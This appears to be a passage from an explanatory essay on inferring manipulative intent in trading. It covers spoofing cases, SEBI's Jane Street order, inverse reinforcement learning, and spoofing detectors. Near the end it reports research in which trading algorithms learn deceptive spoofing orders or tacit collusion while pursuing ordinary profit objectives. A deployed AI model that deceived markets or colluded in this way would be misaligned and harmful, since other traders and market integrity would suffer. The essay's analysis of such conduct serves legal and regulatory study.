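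Northwest infers the firms' intent from the pattern of their orders, but it does not yet have to prove that inference. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support the claim. In a securities fraud case, those facts must support a strong inference of intent. The first complaint failed in February 2024, but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) states that it failed solely on loss causation, the link between the alleged fraud and the plaintiff's loss. Northwest could therefore go forward on a theory of intent drawn from trading patterns, provided that it could connect those patterns to its losses.

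According to Law360's *Northwest Biotherapeutics, Inc v. Canaccord Genuity LLC et al*, the first complaint was defective because it failed to show that the alleged scheme had lowered the share price in every instance. The timing of the sales makes this hard to show. Suppose a spoofer pushes a share down by two cents at 10:00 and the price recovers by 10:05. A company that sells new shares at 10:02 loses two cents on each, but one that sells at 15:00 loses nothing from that episode. To claim for the later sale, the company has to argue that the effect lasted, perhaps because repeated spoofing kept the price down. Northwest alleged long-term price impact and defended those allegations in *Plaintiff’s Limited Objection to Magistrate Judge Stein’s Report and Recommendation* (2025).

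After Northwest revised its complaint, Judge Gregory Woods let the claims proceed in March 2025 against seven firms, including Citadel Securities and Virtu Americas. He held that Northwest had adequately linked the alleged spoofing to its losses on only some of its share sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities, Virtu Must Face Biotech Stock Spoof Suit* (2025). He did not decide whether any of the firms had spoofed. On 1 May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *Northwest Bio Settles With Canaccord in Stock Manipulation Suit* (2026) reported that one of the seven, Canaccord Genuity, was seeking to settle. Judge Woods had asked for a revised dismissal order because the parties had not disclosed their terms. The other six firms remained in the case.

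The criminal court in Coscia's case had a much easier task when it estimated losses for sentencing. Ripple accepted Coscia's $1.4 million gain as a substitute for other traders' losses, because tracing thousands of anonymous trades would have been impractical. He reasoned that prices would not have moved without the spoofing, so everyone who traded with the small orders lost something. That claim about what would have happened without the large orders is more plausible for a price change within a fraction of a second than for a share price over nearly five years.

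### Whether a pattern is enough

The case for relying on patterns starts from ordinary criminal law, where defendants rarely announce their intent and courts let juries infer it from conduct in every kind of prosecution. Ripple quoted an earlier ruling that direct evidence of a mental state is usually difficult or impossible to provide. If proving spoofing required a confession or an incriminating message, a careful spoofer who worked alone would be almost impossible to convict.

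Repetition rules out a change of mind as the explanation for most cancellations. Coscia placed 24,814 large orders on ICE, and only about 124 filled. If they had traded as often as his small orders, about 12,900 would have filled, a difference too large to reasonably attribute to chance.

The difference between how often he cancelled his large orders and his small ones is even better evidence, because it rebuts the objection that all fast traders cancel orders. A trader who cancels often because he is quick, cautious or worried about news should cancel both kinds often. The comparison with other traders shows that ordinary business in the same market did not require such a difference.

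These comparisons rule out chance and general caution, but not every lawful strategy. The market maker in the earlier example, who was trying to reduce a holding, sent the same messages as the spoofer. A large order also exposes its owner to more risk. A trader who offers 50 contracts and quickly sells five may suspect that the buyer knows something, and may cancel the other 45. Coscia's large orders risked up to $50 million at times, so his remark about risk was not absurd. Unusual trading is not in itself illegal either, and the first firm to use a new lawful strategy will look different from every other firm.

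Most of the figures in the table measure the same habit, cancelling large orders quickly. An order that stays open for milliseconds has little chance of trading, so Coscia's short order durations partly explain his low fill rates. The ratio of order size to trade size follows mainly from the fill rates and the two order sizes. A jury that treated each figure as separate confirmation would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

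A lawful explanation still has to fit the whole sequence of orders. Fear of a better-informed buyer can explain why Coscia cancelled a large order after a partial fill, but not why he cancelled one after a small order on the other side had filled, or why he kept placing large orders if he feared having them filled. A pattern for which the defendant has no coherent commercial reason is strong evidence of intent. The evidence against Flotron was weaker because the sequences were a small selection from his trading, and because he traded by hand and could have had a different reason each time.

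Histed and colleagues highly doubt that the government can win a trial on statistics and trading patterns alone. Histed supervised the Coscia investigation as a prosecutor, but by 2018 he and his co-authors worked for a law firm and were writing for lawyers who defend traders. Their main evidence is the Flotron verdict, which is a poor test of their view because the jury had to decide whether there was an agreement. The Coscia and Thakkar trials are not clean tests either, because Coscia's jury heard from his programmer and the spoofer in Thakkar's case had confessed.

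Northwest's lawsuit may show a more limited use for patterns, which is to help a civil claim survive a motion to dismiss. A claim that survives normally proceeds to discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Northwest could ask the remaining firms for their programs' source code, settings and log files, and for staff messages, if the firms have kept them.

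## Jane Street in India: the same trades read as manipulation and as arbitrage

A spoofer tries to avoid trading with his large orders, but the trading firm Jane Street completed the trades that India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), calls manipulation. Cancellation rates therefore reveal little about the firm's purpose. SEBI believes Jane Street bought bank shares to distort option prices. Jane Street says it was doing index arbitrage, which means profiting from a gap between an index's prices in two markets.

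SEBI made its case in an interim order of 3 July 2025, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). The order barred four Jane Street companies from the Indian market. SEBI also said it would seize 48.4 billion rupees (about $570 million) in what it considered unlawful gains, according to Fortune (2025). SEBI issued these provisional findings before holding a formal hearing.

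### The trades of 17 January 2024

Most of the order concerns Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares weighted by market value, on days when options on the index expired. A call option on an index pays its owner the amount by which the index finishes above a set level, called the strike, and a put option pays the amount by which it finishes below. When the index rises, calls normally become more expensive and puts cheaper.

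SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024, when Bank Nifty opened about 3 per cent lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank, its largest member. Between 9:15 and 11:47 Jane Street bought ₹43.7 billion of bank shares and futures on those shares. It accounted for about 15 to 25 per cent of trading in nearly all of them. Over the same period it bought puts and sold calls on the index, both of which profit from a fall. Its short exposure to the index through options grew by ₹321.1 billion, 7.3 times the value of its share and futures purchases. With that much added exposure, it stood to gain as much from a small fall in the index as if it had sold short ₹321.1 billion of the shares in it.

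From 11:49 until the close at 15:30, Jane Street sold ₹53.7 billion of the shares and futures, more than it had bought. The index closed about 1 per cent below its opening level. Jane Street lost ₹616 million on the day's trading in shares and futures but made ₹7.35 billion on Bank Nifty options.

Suppose the morning's buying raised the share price of every bank in the index by 1 per cent. The index would rise by 1 per cent, or about 470 points. Jane Street would pay at most ₹437 million extra for its shares and futures. If option prices followed the index up, it could take on its short position on terms ₹3.2 billion better, and it would keep that gain when the index fell back. A trader whose option positions are much larger than its share positions can therefore afford to lose money on the shares.

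SEBI argued that option prices would follow the index because most options traders watch it without trading the shares. On 17 January about 1.6 million people and firms traded Bank Nifty options, while 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the largest banks.

SEBI inferred intent from the size and aggressiveness of the share trades, their reversal on the same day and the loss they made. It could find no economic reason for them apart from their effect on the options. It reasoned that Jane Street, unlike the people buying its calls, knew it would sell the shares later and that the index would then probably fall. Jane Street's trading in the banks' shares and futures was also four to five times as large on 17 January as on the days before and after. SEBI reached these conclusions "by preponderance of probability", a lower standard than prosecutors had to meet in the spoofing trials.

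SEBI found this pattern on 15 days. For six other days, it alleges "extended marking the close", in which a trader buys or sells heavily near the end of the day to move the closing price that determines what the options pay.

### How arbitrage could produce the same trades

A trader who sells a call and buys a put with the same strike gains from any fall in the index and loses from any rise, as if he had sold the index itself. The two option prices therefore imply a price for the index. On the day the options expire, when interest is negligible, the formula is:

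implied index level = strike + call price − put price

If the implied level is above the actual index, an arbitrageur sells the index through options and buys the shares. Suppose the options imply 47,300 and the index is at 47,000. He earns the 300-point difference whether the index rises or falls. If it closes at 46,000, he loses 1,000 points on the shares and gains 1,300 on the options. If it closes at 48,000, he gains 1,000 on the shares and loses 700 on the options.

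The options expire at the close, and any shares he still held would then be a bet on the banks. He therefore sells the shares the same day, at a loss if the market has fallen. The reversal and the loss that SEBI found suspicious are both normal in arbitrage.

Jane Street has called its trades conventional index arbitrage (Tiwari, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*). In August 2024 it told SEBI that the trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta", meaning a position's exposure to small price moves. SEBI dismissed this as a bland statement. Jane Street's counsel has since argued that bank shares sometimes moved in the opposite direction to its trades. That is weak evidence, because buying can hold up a share that would otherwise have fallen further.

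### The gap between options and shares

SEBI published enough option prices to check whether there was a gap to exploit in the first eight minutes of 17 January. The table below applies the formula to its figures for options with a strike of 47,000:

| End of minute | Bank Nifty | Level implied by options | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814.0 | 47,335.0 | 521.0 |
| 9:17 | 47,014.5 | 47,109.4 | 94.9 |
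| 9:20 | 47,143.7 | 47,236.9 | 93.2 |
| 9:22 | 47,177.0 | 47,186.5 | 9.5 |

The gap was large, and Jane Street traded in the direction that would profit from it. The table uses last traded prices, which may be a few seconds out of date in a fast market, but other strikes also give a gap of more than 500 points at the end of the first minute. Jane Street's options trades also had the form expected of arbitrage. At the 47,200 strike, its net sales of calls covered about 740,000 units of the index, and it bought puts on about 843,000.

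The table also complicates SEBI's account of how Jane Street misled option traders. Between the ends of the 9:15 and 9:22 minutes, the index rose by 363 points, but the price of the 47,000 call fell from about ₹480 to ₹308. Option traders had already valued the index well above the price of its shares. SEBI could reply that without Jane Street's buying, option prices would have fallen to match the shares, and Jane Street would have sold its calls for less. The two accounts differ about what would have happened without the purchases, and the prices do not show that.

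The gap had almost disappeared by 9:22, but Jane Street kept buying for more than two hours. The gap may have reopened in that time. An investigator with second-by-second prices from both markets could check whether Jane Street bought mainly when the options implied a higher index level than the shares did, as an arbitrageur would, or bought regardless of the gap.

### Sizes, shares and timing

The sizes of Jane Street's trades fit arbitrage badly. An arbitrageur wants the two sides to match, but Jane Street's purchases offset only about 14 per cent of the short exposure it added that morning. Even a 1 per cent gain on all ₹43.7 billion of purchases would account for only ₹437 million of its combined gain of about ₹6.7 billion. Most of the money came from betting that the index would fall. Such a bet is legal, and a trader can make one alongside an honest arbitrage, but it gave Jane Street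 a reason to want the index high in the morning and low at the close.

Jane Street also didn't buy the banks in proportion to their index weights. HDFC Bank was the largest member of the index but made up only about 7 per cent of Jane Street's morning purchases. In the afternoon Jane Street sold about four times as much HDFC Bank as it had bought. It may have expected the bank's shares to keep falling after the poor results. Trading on that expectation would be lawful, but it would not be index arbitrage.

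The timing of the reversal is the best evidence for SEBI's case. Arbitrageurs normally sell their shares as they close their options or as the options expire, so both positions shrink together. Jane Street started selling within three minutes of its last purchases, almost four hours before the options expired. Its short exposure through options kept growing for two more hours and peaked at ₹466 billion at 13:53. Some of that growth may have come from moves in the index, which change the exposure of existing options. The record of Jane Street's options trades would show how much came from new trades.

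The firm's code and settings would provide more direct evidence. An arbitrage program needs the gap as an input and should stop buying shares when the gap closes. A program designed to move the index would need an estimate of how far each purchase would move it. Jane Street accounted for close to 25 per cent of the trading in many of the shares, in both the morning and the afternoon, which suggests that someone had set the program to take about a quarter of the volume. Traders often use such a limit to avoid moving the price. Internal messages might show whether that was the reason here, or whether somebody had worked out how much share-buying the options position could fund.

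SEBI's choice of days weakens its evidence of a pattern. It ranked Jane Street's days by profit on Bank Nifty options and looked for expiry days among the top 30. This tends to select days when the index happened to move in Jane Street's favour. Prosecutors had been similarly selective when they picked out a few hundred of Andre Flotron's trades. A fairer test would include the expiry days when Jane Street lost money.

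SEBI's price-impact figures also don't show how much Jane Street's trades raised the index. For each trade, SEBI took the change in price from the previous trade, then added up the changes separately for Jane Street and for everyone else. On this measure, Jane Street's morning purchases of shares pushed the index up by 49,048 points and the other traders pushed it down by 49,194. These cannot be estimates of what would have happened without Jane Street, because the index would have fallen below zero. Suppose a buyer pays ₹990.05 for a share, a seller then accepts ₹990.00, and they repeat this 1,000 times. The method attributes a rise of ₹50 to the buyer, although the price never moves by more than ₹0.05. The figures do show that Jane Street was willing to pay the offer price.

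### The dispute over documents

Jane Street deposited the money in an escrow account, and SEBI lifted the trading ban later in July 2025. In September, Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal for access to documents. The tribunal paused SEBI's hearing of the case (Telegraph India, *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*). SEBI's counsel said that the investigation was continuing and might grow much wider (Tiwari, 2025, *Sebi refuses more data to US trading firm Jane Street*).

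After several postponements, the tribunal heard arguments in the autumn of 2026. On 21 October it reserved its decision on the documents, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling, final order or settlement.

Jane Street particularly wants material from two earlier reviews, one by the National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and one by SEBI's surveillance department a month later. Both reportedly found no evidence that its trades had influenced the index to benefit its options, and advised against further action. Its lawyer said the reviews covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months in SEBI's order, according to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*. He also asked for a complaint by a hedge fund from the United Arab Emirates, which he believes led SEBI to investigate again. If his description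 is accurate, two teams with access to official trading data saw no manipulation in a period where a third team found many instances. However, the reviews are not public and may not have examined the same days as closely.

Jane Street has also asked for order logs that identify its counterparties. SEBI masked the names and says they are irrelevant because it does not allege collusion. The names could still help test SEBI's claim that Jane Street enticed small investors. If most buyers of Jane Street's calls were professional firms that also traded the shares, the claim would be harder to believe.

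SEBI told the tribunal that it had not relied on the order logs at all, according to Tiwari, in *Jane Street to SAT*. That is surprising, because SEBI's order against Jane Street reports how many of the firm's trading orders were above, at or below the last traded price. Jane Street's counsel also said the metadata of SEBI's electronic files showed that part of the material on "extended marking the close" was prepared on 23 July 2025, almost three weeks after SEBI's order.

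SEBI wants Jane Street to explain its strategies. SEBI's counsel said the order would "probably be vacated" if the firm could show that it had not manipulated the market. Reports of the hearings mention no source code, program settings or traders' messages. SEBI began its inquiry after reading about a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its proprietary strategies for Indian options. Useful documents probably exist, because the firm had to be able to describe those strategies to sue over them.

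### CFTC v. Wilson and the artificial price

In 2018, a US court considered whether placing bids that a trader knows will move a price in its favour is manipulation. The CFTC had sued the trading firm DRW and its chief executive, Donald Wilson, over bids for an interest-rate futures contract. DRW placed the bids during the 15-minute window that determined the contract's settlement price, when it already held positions that would gain if that price rose.

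Judge Richard Sullivan found it undisputed that the defendants knew their bids would raise the settlement price (Skadden, 2018). He still ruled for them because the CFTC had not proved that they intended to create an artificial price, meaning one that does not reflect genuine supply and demand. He rejected the CFTC's argument that a price is artificial if a trader structured bids to affect it, and he found no evidence that the price was artificial (Cleary Gottlieb, *District Court Issues Significant Decision on Market Manipulation Standard*). On his reading, a trader who sincerely wants to buy at his bid can lawfully place it even if he knows it will also help his other positions. The CFTC did not appeal (A&O Shearman, *CFTC Declines To Appeal Ruling*).

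The ruling applied an older US law because DRW had stopped the trading before a newer rule against manipulation took effect. Another court has read the newer rule as requiring deception, according to *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation*. SEBI is enforcing Indian rules against fraudulent and unfair trading, so it does not have to meet either US test.

Under Sullivan's test, SEBI could not win just by proving that Jane Street knew its purchases would raise the index and help its options. Jane Street could point to the 521-point gap and argue that its buying moved the shares towards the price that the much larger options market already implied. SEBI would have a stronger case about the afternoon, when Jane Street sold more than it had bought while its short exposure through options was still growing.

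## Inferring an algorithm's objective from its orders

In the Jane Street dispute, SEBI and the firm each start with a purpose and argue that the orders fit it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with a record of behaviour and calculates which objective that behaviour would serve best. If it worked reliably on order records, a regulator could feed in an account's orders and get back the program's objective.

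In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer assigns a numerical reward to each step a program can take. The program learns by trial and error which actions earn the largest total. Its situation at each step is its state, and the rule it learns for choosing an action in every state is its policy. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the states and actions as given and searches for the reward. The analyst has to assume something about how well the program pursues that reward. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the usual assumption, that the trader behaves optimally or nearly so.

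### Sorting traders in the E-mini market

The best-known attempts to infer an algorithm's objective from market data are by a University of Virginia group and Andrei Kirilenko, a former CFTC employee. In *Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies*, Yang, Paddrik and colleagues (2012) distinguished high-frequency trading from other strategies in a simulated E-mini market with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

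*Gaussian process-based algorithmic trading strategy identification* (Yang, Qiao and colleagues, 2015) moved to real data, using a month of E-mini order records, timed to the millisecond, that identified the account and trader behind every order, change and cancellation. It described each moment by five variables: the imbalance between buy and sell orders at four price levels, and the account's own holding. Each variable could be low, neutral or high, which gives 3⁵ or 243 states. A trader had 22 possible actions, such as placing or cancelling an order in one of ten price ranges.

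Many rewards would fit each account's behaviour, so Yang and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to assign a probability to every possible reward before looking at the trades. They then updated those probabilities with the observed trades, took the most probable reward for each account, and used these rewards as features for sorting accounts into types. They report accurate classification, and consistently better results than an older method that sorts accounts by trading volume and holdings. The older method was a weak baseline, since it put only 36 per cent of 120 accounts in the same category throughout the four weeks.

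Sorting traders into types is much easier than recovering their purposes. An inferred reward is enough for sorting if it differs between types and stays fairly stable within each, even if nobody wrote that reward into the program. The types don't establish purpose either, since a spoofer who trades often and holds little would be grouped with the honest market makers. Yang and colleagues call their model a "surrogate" for the trader's decision process. *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading* (2018) also qualifies its estimates of traders' attitudes to risk, noting that traders may not think in terms of any such objective or know their own tolerance for risk.

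### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the condition that a reward must meet to explain a policy. In every state s, the observed action must be worth at least as much as any other action a:

Q(s, observed action) ≥ Q(s, a)

Here Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow if the program then returns to its usual policy. A reward of zero for everything always meets this condition, because both sides are then zero, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that makes the observed action beat the next-best one by the largest margin, with a preference for rewards that are mostly zero. This produces a single answer, but the preference comes from the analyst, not the data.

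An earlier paper by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, contains a less obvious source of ambiguity. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state. Whenever the program moves from state s to state s′, add this to its reward:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy does not change, because each state's Φ is added when the program arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and the two cancel after discounting. Over a long run, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no action can affect that.

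A simplified version of the earlier spoofing program illustrates the problem. When no large sell order is showing, the program can show one or wait. When one is showing, the program can buy 200 shares with a small order and cancel the large one, or leave everything as it is. For simplicity, the purchase always succeeds. The observed program shows the large order, buys and cancels, and then starts again. One reward that explains this pays 2 units for each purchase and nothing for anything else. Now set γ to 0.9 and let Φ be 2 when the large order is showing and 0 otherwise:

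| Step | Purchase reward | Reward after adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Show the large order | 0 | 1.8 |
| Wait with no large order showing | 0 | 0 |
| Buy 200 shares and cancel the large order | 2 | 0 |
| Leave the large order showing | 0 | −0.2 |

Under the purchase reward, a trader makes money by buying shares cheaply. Under the altered reward, the trader gains from showing a large order, loses by leaving it in the market and gets nothing from the purchase. A prosecutor would much prefer the altered reward, because it comes close to describing spoofing. But the same policy is best under both rewards, and by the same margin. When no large order is in the market, showing one immediately is worth 9.47 units in total under either reward, and waiting a step first is worth 8.53. More orders of the same kind would therefore not help an analyst choose between the two rewards.

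Both results assume that the program maximises its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) dropped that assumption in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* and found a much larger set of explanations, because any behaviour fits many pairs of a reward and a degree of rationality. The program in the table might be earning 2 units per purchase and choosing its actions well, or losing 2 units per purchase and always choosing the worst action.

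Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest pair of reward and reasoning does not work, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. The policy can be derived from a description of the true reward and reasoning, and a few more words then give a different pair, such as "the reward is 1 for doing whatever this policy does, and the program maximises it". The true pair may well be more complicated than this one, especially if the reasoning contains particular mistakes.

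Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about human preferences, but trading programs can also fail to serve their owners' objectives, as Knight Capital's router did. An analyst who assumed the router's behaviour was near-optimal would have had to find a reward that made its losing trades desirable, and would have missed the fault.

### The missing state

An analyst also needs to know the state in which the program took each action, but an order-level audit trail supplies only part of that information. The 243 states in the E-mini study cover the order book and the account's holding but leave out forecasts, timers and prices in other markets.

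In the earlier example, a change in the futures price prompted the market maker's program to cancel its large offer. An analyst without that price might see the program cancel in, say, 70 per cent of apparently identical situations, and would have to attribute the difference to randomness or to a mild preference for cancelling large orders. With the price included, the same cancellations follow a fixed rule with an ordinary commercial reason. Omitting the price can therefore lead the analyst to infer a different and more incriminating reward, as well as making the estimate less precise. Yang and colleagues allowed for random-looking behaviour partly because a fixed policy can appear random when observations are imperfect. This allowance keeps the calculation from failing but does not supply the missing price.

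### What assumptions and varied conditions can do

Defenders of inverse reinforcement learning reasonably reply that nobody seriously believes a trading firm pays for servers and exchange connections to pursue a reward of zero. Analysts can rule out such answers with ordinary knowledge about firms, just as juries use ordinary knowledge to infer intent from conduct.

*Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics* (2019) handles the ambiguity with the maximum entropy method, which assumes that the probability of a trader taking an action falls exponentially as the action gets worse. The frequency of second-best choices then measures how much worse they are than the best ones. A reward of zero no longer fits all behavior, because it would make all actions equally likely. But adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward still doesn't change the predicted behavior, because it shifts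 the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

Varied conditions can deal with that problem too. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under a similar assumption an analyst can recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching behaviour in two sufficiently different environments. Suppose, in the example above, that for an hour nobody is willing to sell, so the small order cannot fill. Under the purchase reward, the program gains nothing by showing the large order. If showing it still earns 1.8 and cancelling it costs nothing, the program will keep showing and cancelling it throughout the hour.

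The test depends on the rewards staying the same when conditions change. If somebody added a penalty of 2 units for cancelling without a purchase to the altered reward, the two rewards would again lead to the same behaviour. An investigator could fairly reject such a penalty as contrived, but would be relying on knowledge of how firms write programs. Somebody with a copy of the program could run it under many conditions, whereas an investigator with only the audit trail has to wait for the market to produce a useful one and then recognise it from the recorded data.

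These replies support using the method to compare a few plausible explanations, but not to discover a purpose that nobody has thought of. An analyst who assumes from the start that firms seek profit learns little by finding that they do.

### How spoofing detectors get their labels

Most automated spoofing detectors flag orders that resemble known or expected spoofing, rather than trying to infer a reward function. Their claimed accuracy therefore depends on who decided which orders were spoofs, and how.

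Lin and Yang (2025) present a spoofing detector in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*. They inserted synthetic spoofing episodes of their own design into one day of trading in Cisco, Tesla and Intel shares. In each episode, a small genuine order accompanied 10 to 15 deceptive orders on the other side of the book, spread over five price levels. The deceptive orders added up to five or six times the average order size and disappeared together 100 to 500 milliseconds after the genuine order traded.

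The best version of the detector found 95 per cent of the manipulated orders in the test data, but only 40 per cent of the orders it flagged were manipulated. Manipulated orders made up 5 per cent of the test data, compared with 0.03 per cent of the training data. The test results imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 7.5 per cent of normal orders. With the same error rates in a market where 0.03 per cent of orders were manipulated, about one flag in 260 would be correct.

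The synthetic episodes are a fair test of whether software can find a known pattern in noisy data, but not of whether it can distinguish a spoofer from an honest trader who produces the same pattern, because no such honest traders were inserted. Lin and Yang also counted the original orders as normal because nobody had reported manipulation in them, so any undetected spoofing would count as honest trading.

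Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, used no labels. They trained a neural network on orders from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to predict how the price would move in the second after each new order. For every order, they then calculated whether it would have reduced the expected costs of a hypothetical trader who wanted to sell $100 of the currency on the other side of the book. They flagged large orders that would have done so as suspicious, which amounted to 31 per cent of 8.6 million large orders over four days.

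That is an estimate of how often spoofing would have been profitable under the model's assumptions, not of how often anyone spoofed. The rule does not depend on whether the sender cancelled the order or had anything to sell, and Fabre and Challet acknowledge that they cannot detect manipulation with certainty without trader identities. They cite the larger price moves that followed flagged orders as support for their method. But the rule tends to flag orders that the network predicts will move the price, so this mainly confirms the network's forecasts, and an honest investor's large order can also move the price.

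Earlier detectors had similar difficulties. Kularatnam and Stathaki (2024), in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, report 91 per cent accuracy, but a separate labelling algorithm had decided which episodes counted as spoofing. The test also contained only buy-side and sell-side spoofing, so the network only had to identify the side. When they added neutral episodes, accuracy fell to 86 per cent, and the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 80 to 46. Li, Polukarov and Ventre (2023), in *Detecting Financial Market Manipulation with Statistical Physics Tools*, inserted synthetic spoofs because nobody had labelled the real ones. In their data, traders eventually cancelled about 98.6 per cent of the orders that entered the book, so cancellation is almost useless as a label.

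Other researchers have used hand-set thresholds or prosecuted cases. Fabre and Challet cite Lee, Eom and Park (2013) for the rule of thumb that a suspicious order is at least about twice the average size, and Do and Putniņš (2023) for a dataset of prosecutions. Prosecuted cases come closest to a finding about intent, though many defendants settle without admitting anything. They also include only spoofers the authorities noticed. A detector trained on cases like Michael Coscia's may get very good at finding people who trade as he did, but its measured accuracy would not measure how well it finds spoofers who use other methods.

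A detector's accuracy is only its agreement with the labels, and none of these labels, except perhaps some of the prosecuted cases, records why a real trader placed an order. The underlying difficulty, according to Tao, Day and colleagues (2020) in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, is that beyond a loose definition, it is unclear how spoofing differs measurably from other strategies. A detector can still save an investigator a lot of time by choosing which accounts to examine.

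### Programs that learn to manipulate

All of this assumes that somebody chose the manipulative strategy. A program can also discover one while pursuing an ordinary objective.

Tao and colleagues give a simple example of why. A trader wants two shares, which are on offer at 10 and 11, so buying now costs 21. If he waits one step, the price of each share rises by 1 with probability p̄ and otherwise falls by 1, and his expected cost is 19 + 4p̄. He could also place a sell order for one share slightly above the best offer while he waits. This makes supply look larger and lowers the probability of a rise to p. With probability q somebody buys that share, and he has to replace it at an average loss of 1. His expected cost is then:

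19 + 4p + q

The deceptive order is better than waiting whenever q is less than 4(p̄ − p). If the order lowers the probability of a rise from 0.5 to 0.4 and has a 10 per cent chance of filling, the expected cost falls from 21 to 20.7. A learning program that tries all three options often enough will settle on the deceptive order because it is the cheapest. The programmer need not write any instructions about deception, cancellation or other traders' beliefs.

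Tao and colleagues report that Miranda and co-authors found the same tendency in an earlier reinforcement learning model. In that model, a trader who maximised the growth of his investment always used spoofing or "pinging" (sending orders to find hidden ones) unless the market imposed extra transaction costs or fines. In the example above, an expected fine of more than 0.3 per attempt would make spoofing unprofitable.

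Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, modeled the order book and derived conditions under which a market maker's learning algorithm will manipulate it. The algorithm does so to bring its holding back to a preferred level and to improve its chances of completing a purchase and a sale. It manipulates the book more often when the market maker is more willing to bear the risk of holding shares. Spoofing is the special case in which the market maker would rather not have the manipulative orders filled. Cartea and colleagues tested the conditions with Nasdaq data and found that the market was suitable for an algorithm to learn manipulation. They also found that two market makers' algorithms can learn to coordinate their manipulation.

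This is good evidence that manipulation can follow from a profit objective, but it does not show that any firm's program has learned to manipulate. Fabre and Challet's figure of 31 per cent suggests that profitable opportunities to spoof are common on at least one cryptocurrency exchange, although their calculation ignores partial fills, which are a serious risk to a spoofer with a large order.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found a related result for collusion in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They simulated a market in which several well-informed speculators traded through reinforcement learning algorithms. The algorithms sustained profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Collusion is a different offence from spoofing, but it raises the same difficulty, because the law normally looks for an agreement and there was none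 in this market.

A trading program may be trained to imitate an expert before it is trained to make a profit. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes this approach, using a second network to compare the program's trades with the expert's. The program receives a higher reward when the two are hard to tell apart. Reinforcement learning then refines the program. If the expert's trades included spoofing, a program trained this way might copy it, although its training rewarded only resemblance to the expert and then investment returns.

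In most of these cases, an investigator who recovered the objective perfectly would find that it was profit, perhaps adjusted for risk. Coscia had the same objective as honest market makers but used a different method, which the objective does not specify.

### Intent when nobody chose the strategy

Prosecutors could prove Coscia's intent partly by showing what he had asked his programmer to build. If a program learned to spoof on its own, there may have been no such request, and people at the firm may not have known what it would do.

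Bathaee (2018) argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that legal tests of intent assume a person whose reasons a court can examine. If a system's creators cannot explain or predict its decisions, its conduct is poor evidence of what they intended. Fletcher (2021) argues in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* that an algorithm cannot form intent in the legal sense, and that the intent of the people behind it is very hard to prove except in the most blatant cases. Firms therefore have less reason to fear punishment, and so less reason to prevent manipulation.

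A firm that reviews its program's trades may notice that the large orders rarely fill and that profits depend on them. If the firm keeps running the program, staff messages could show that they knew this. But knowledge may not be enough to prove intent, as the CFTC found when it lost its case against DRW. A rule based on knowledge would also give firms a reason not to review their programs' trades closely.

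One answer is to make firms liable for negligence. A court would then ask whether the firm tested, limited and monitored its program with reasonable care. Bathaee's proposal is partly similar. He would largely keep the existing tests for systems that only assist a human decision-maker. For autonomous systems, liability would depend on how transparent the system is, what constraints its creators or users placed on it and how carefully they monitored it. The SEC's case against Knight, which rested on inadequate controls and not on intent, gives some reason to think this approach is workable.

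The main objection is that reasonable care is hard to define for a strategy that nobody foresaw. Any engineer would have recognised Knight's failures, but there is no equally settled test for whether a program might learn to spoof, and a simulated market may not react to fake orders as real traders do. A firm that had taken reasonable care would also owe nothing to traders who lost money because of its program's spoofing.

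Strict liability would remove that last problem by making the firm pay however careful it had been. The firm chose to use the program and kept the profits, so making it bear the losses is not obviously unfair. Bathaee opposes the idea, partly because smaller firms might be unable to bear the risk and would leave the market to larger ones. Strict liability is also harder to apply to manipulation than to an explosion, which everyone can recognise. A cancelled order is lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose, so a law that ignores purpose has to identify spoofing in some other way.

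Fletcher proposes basing liability on harm to the market, so a firm could be liable even if its program had no legally recognisable intent. This would suit a case in which a program repeatedly shifted prices and profited when they moved back. But honest large orders also move prices and can leave other traders worse off, so a court would need to distinguish harmful distortion from ordinary price impact. It would also have to establish how much of the movement the program caused, which SEBI's figures for Jane Street did not show.

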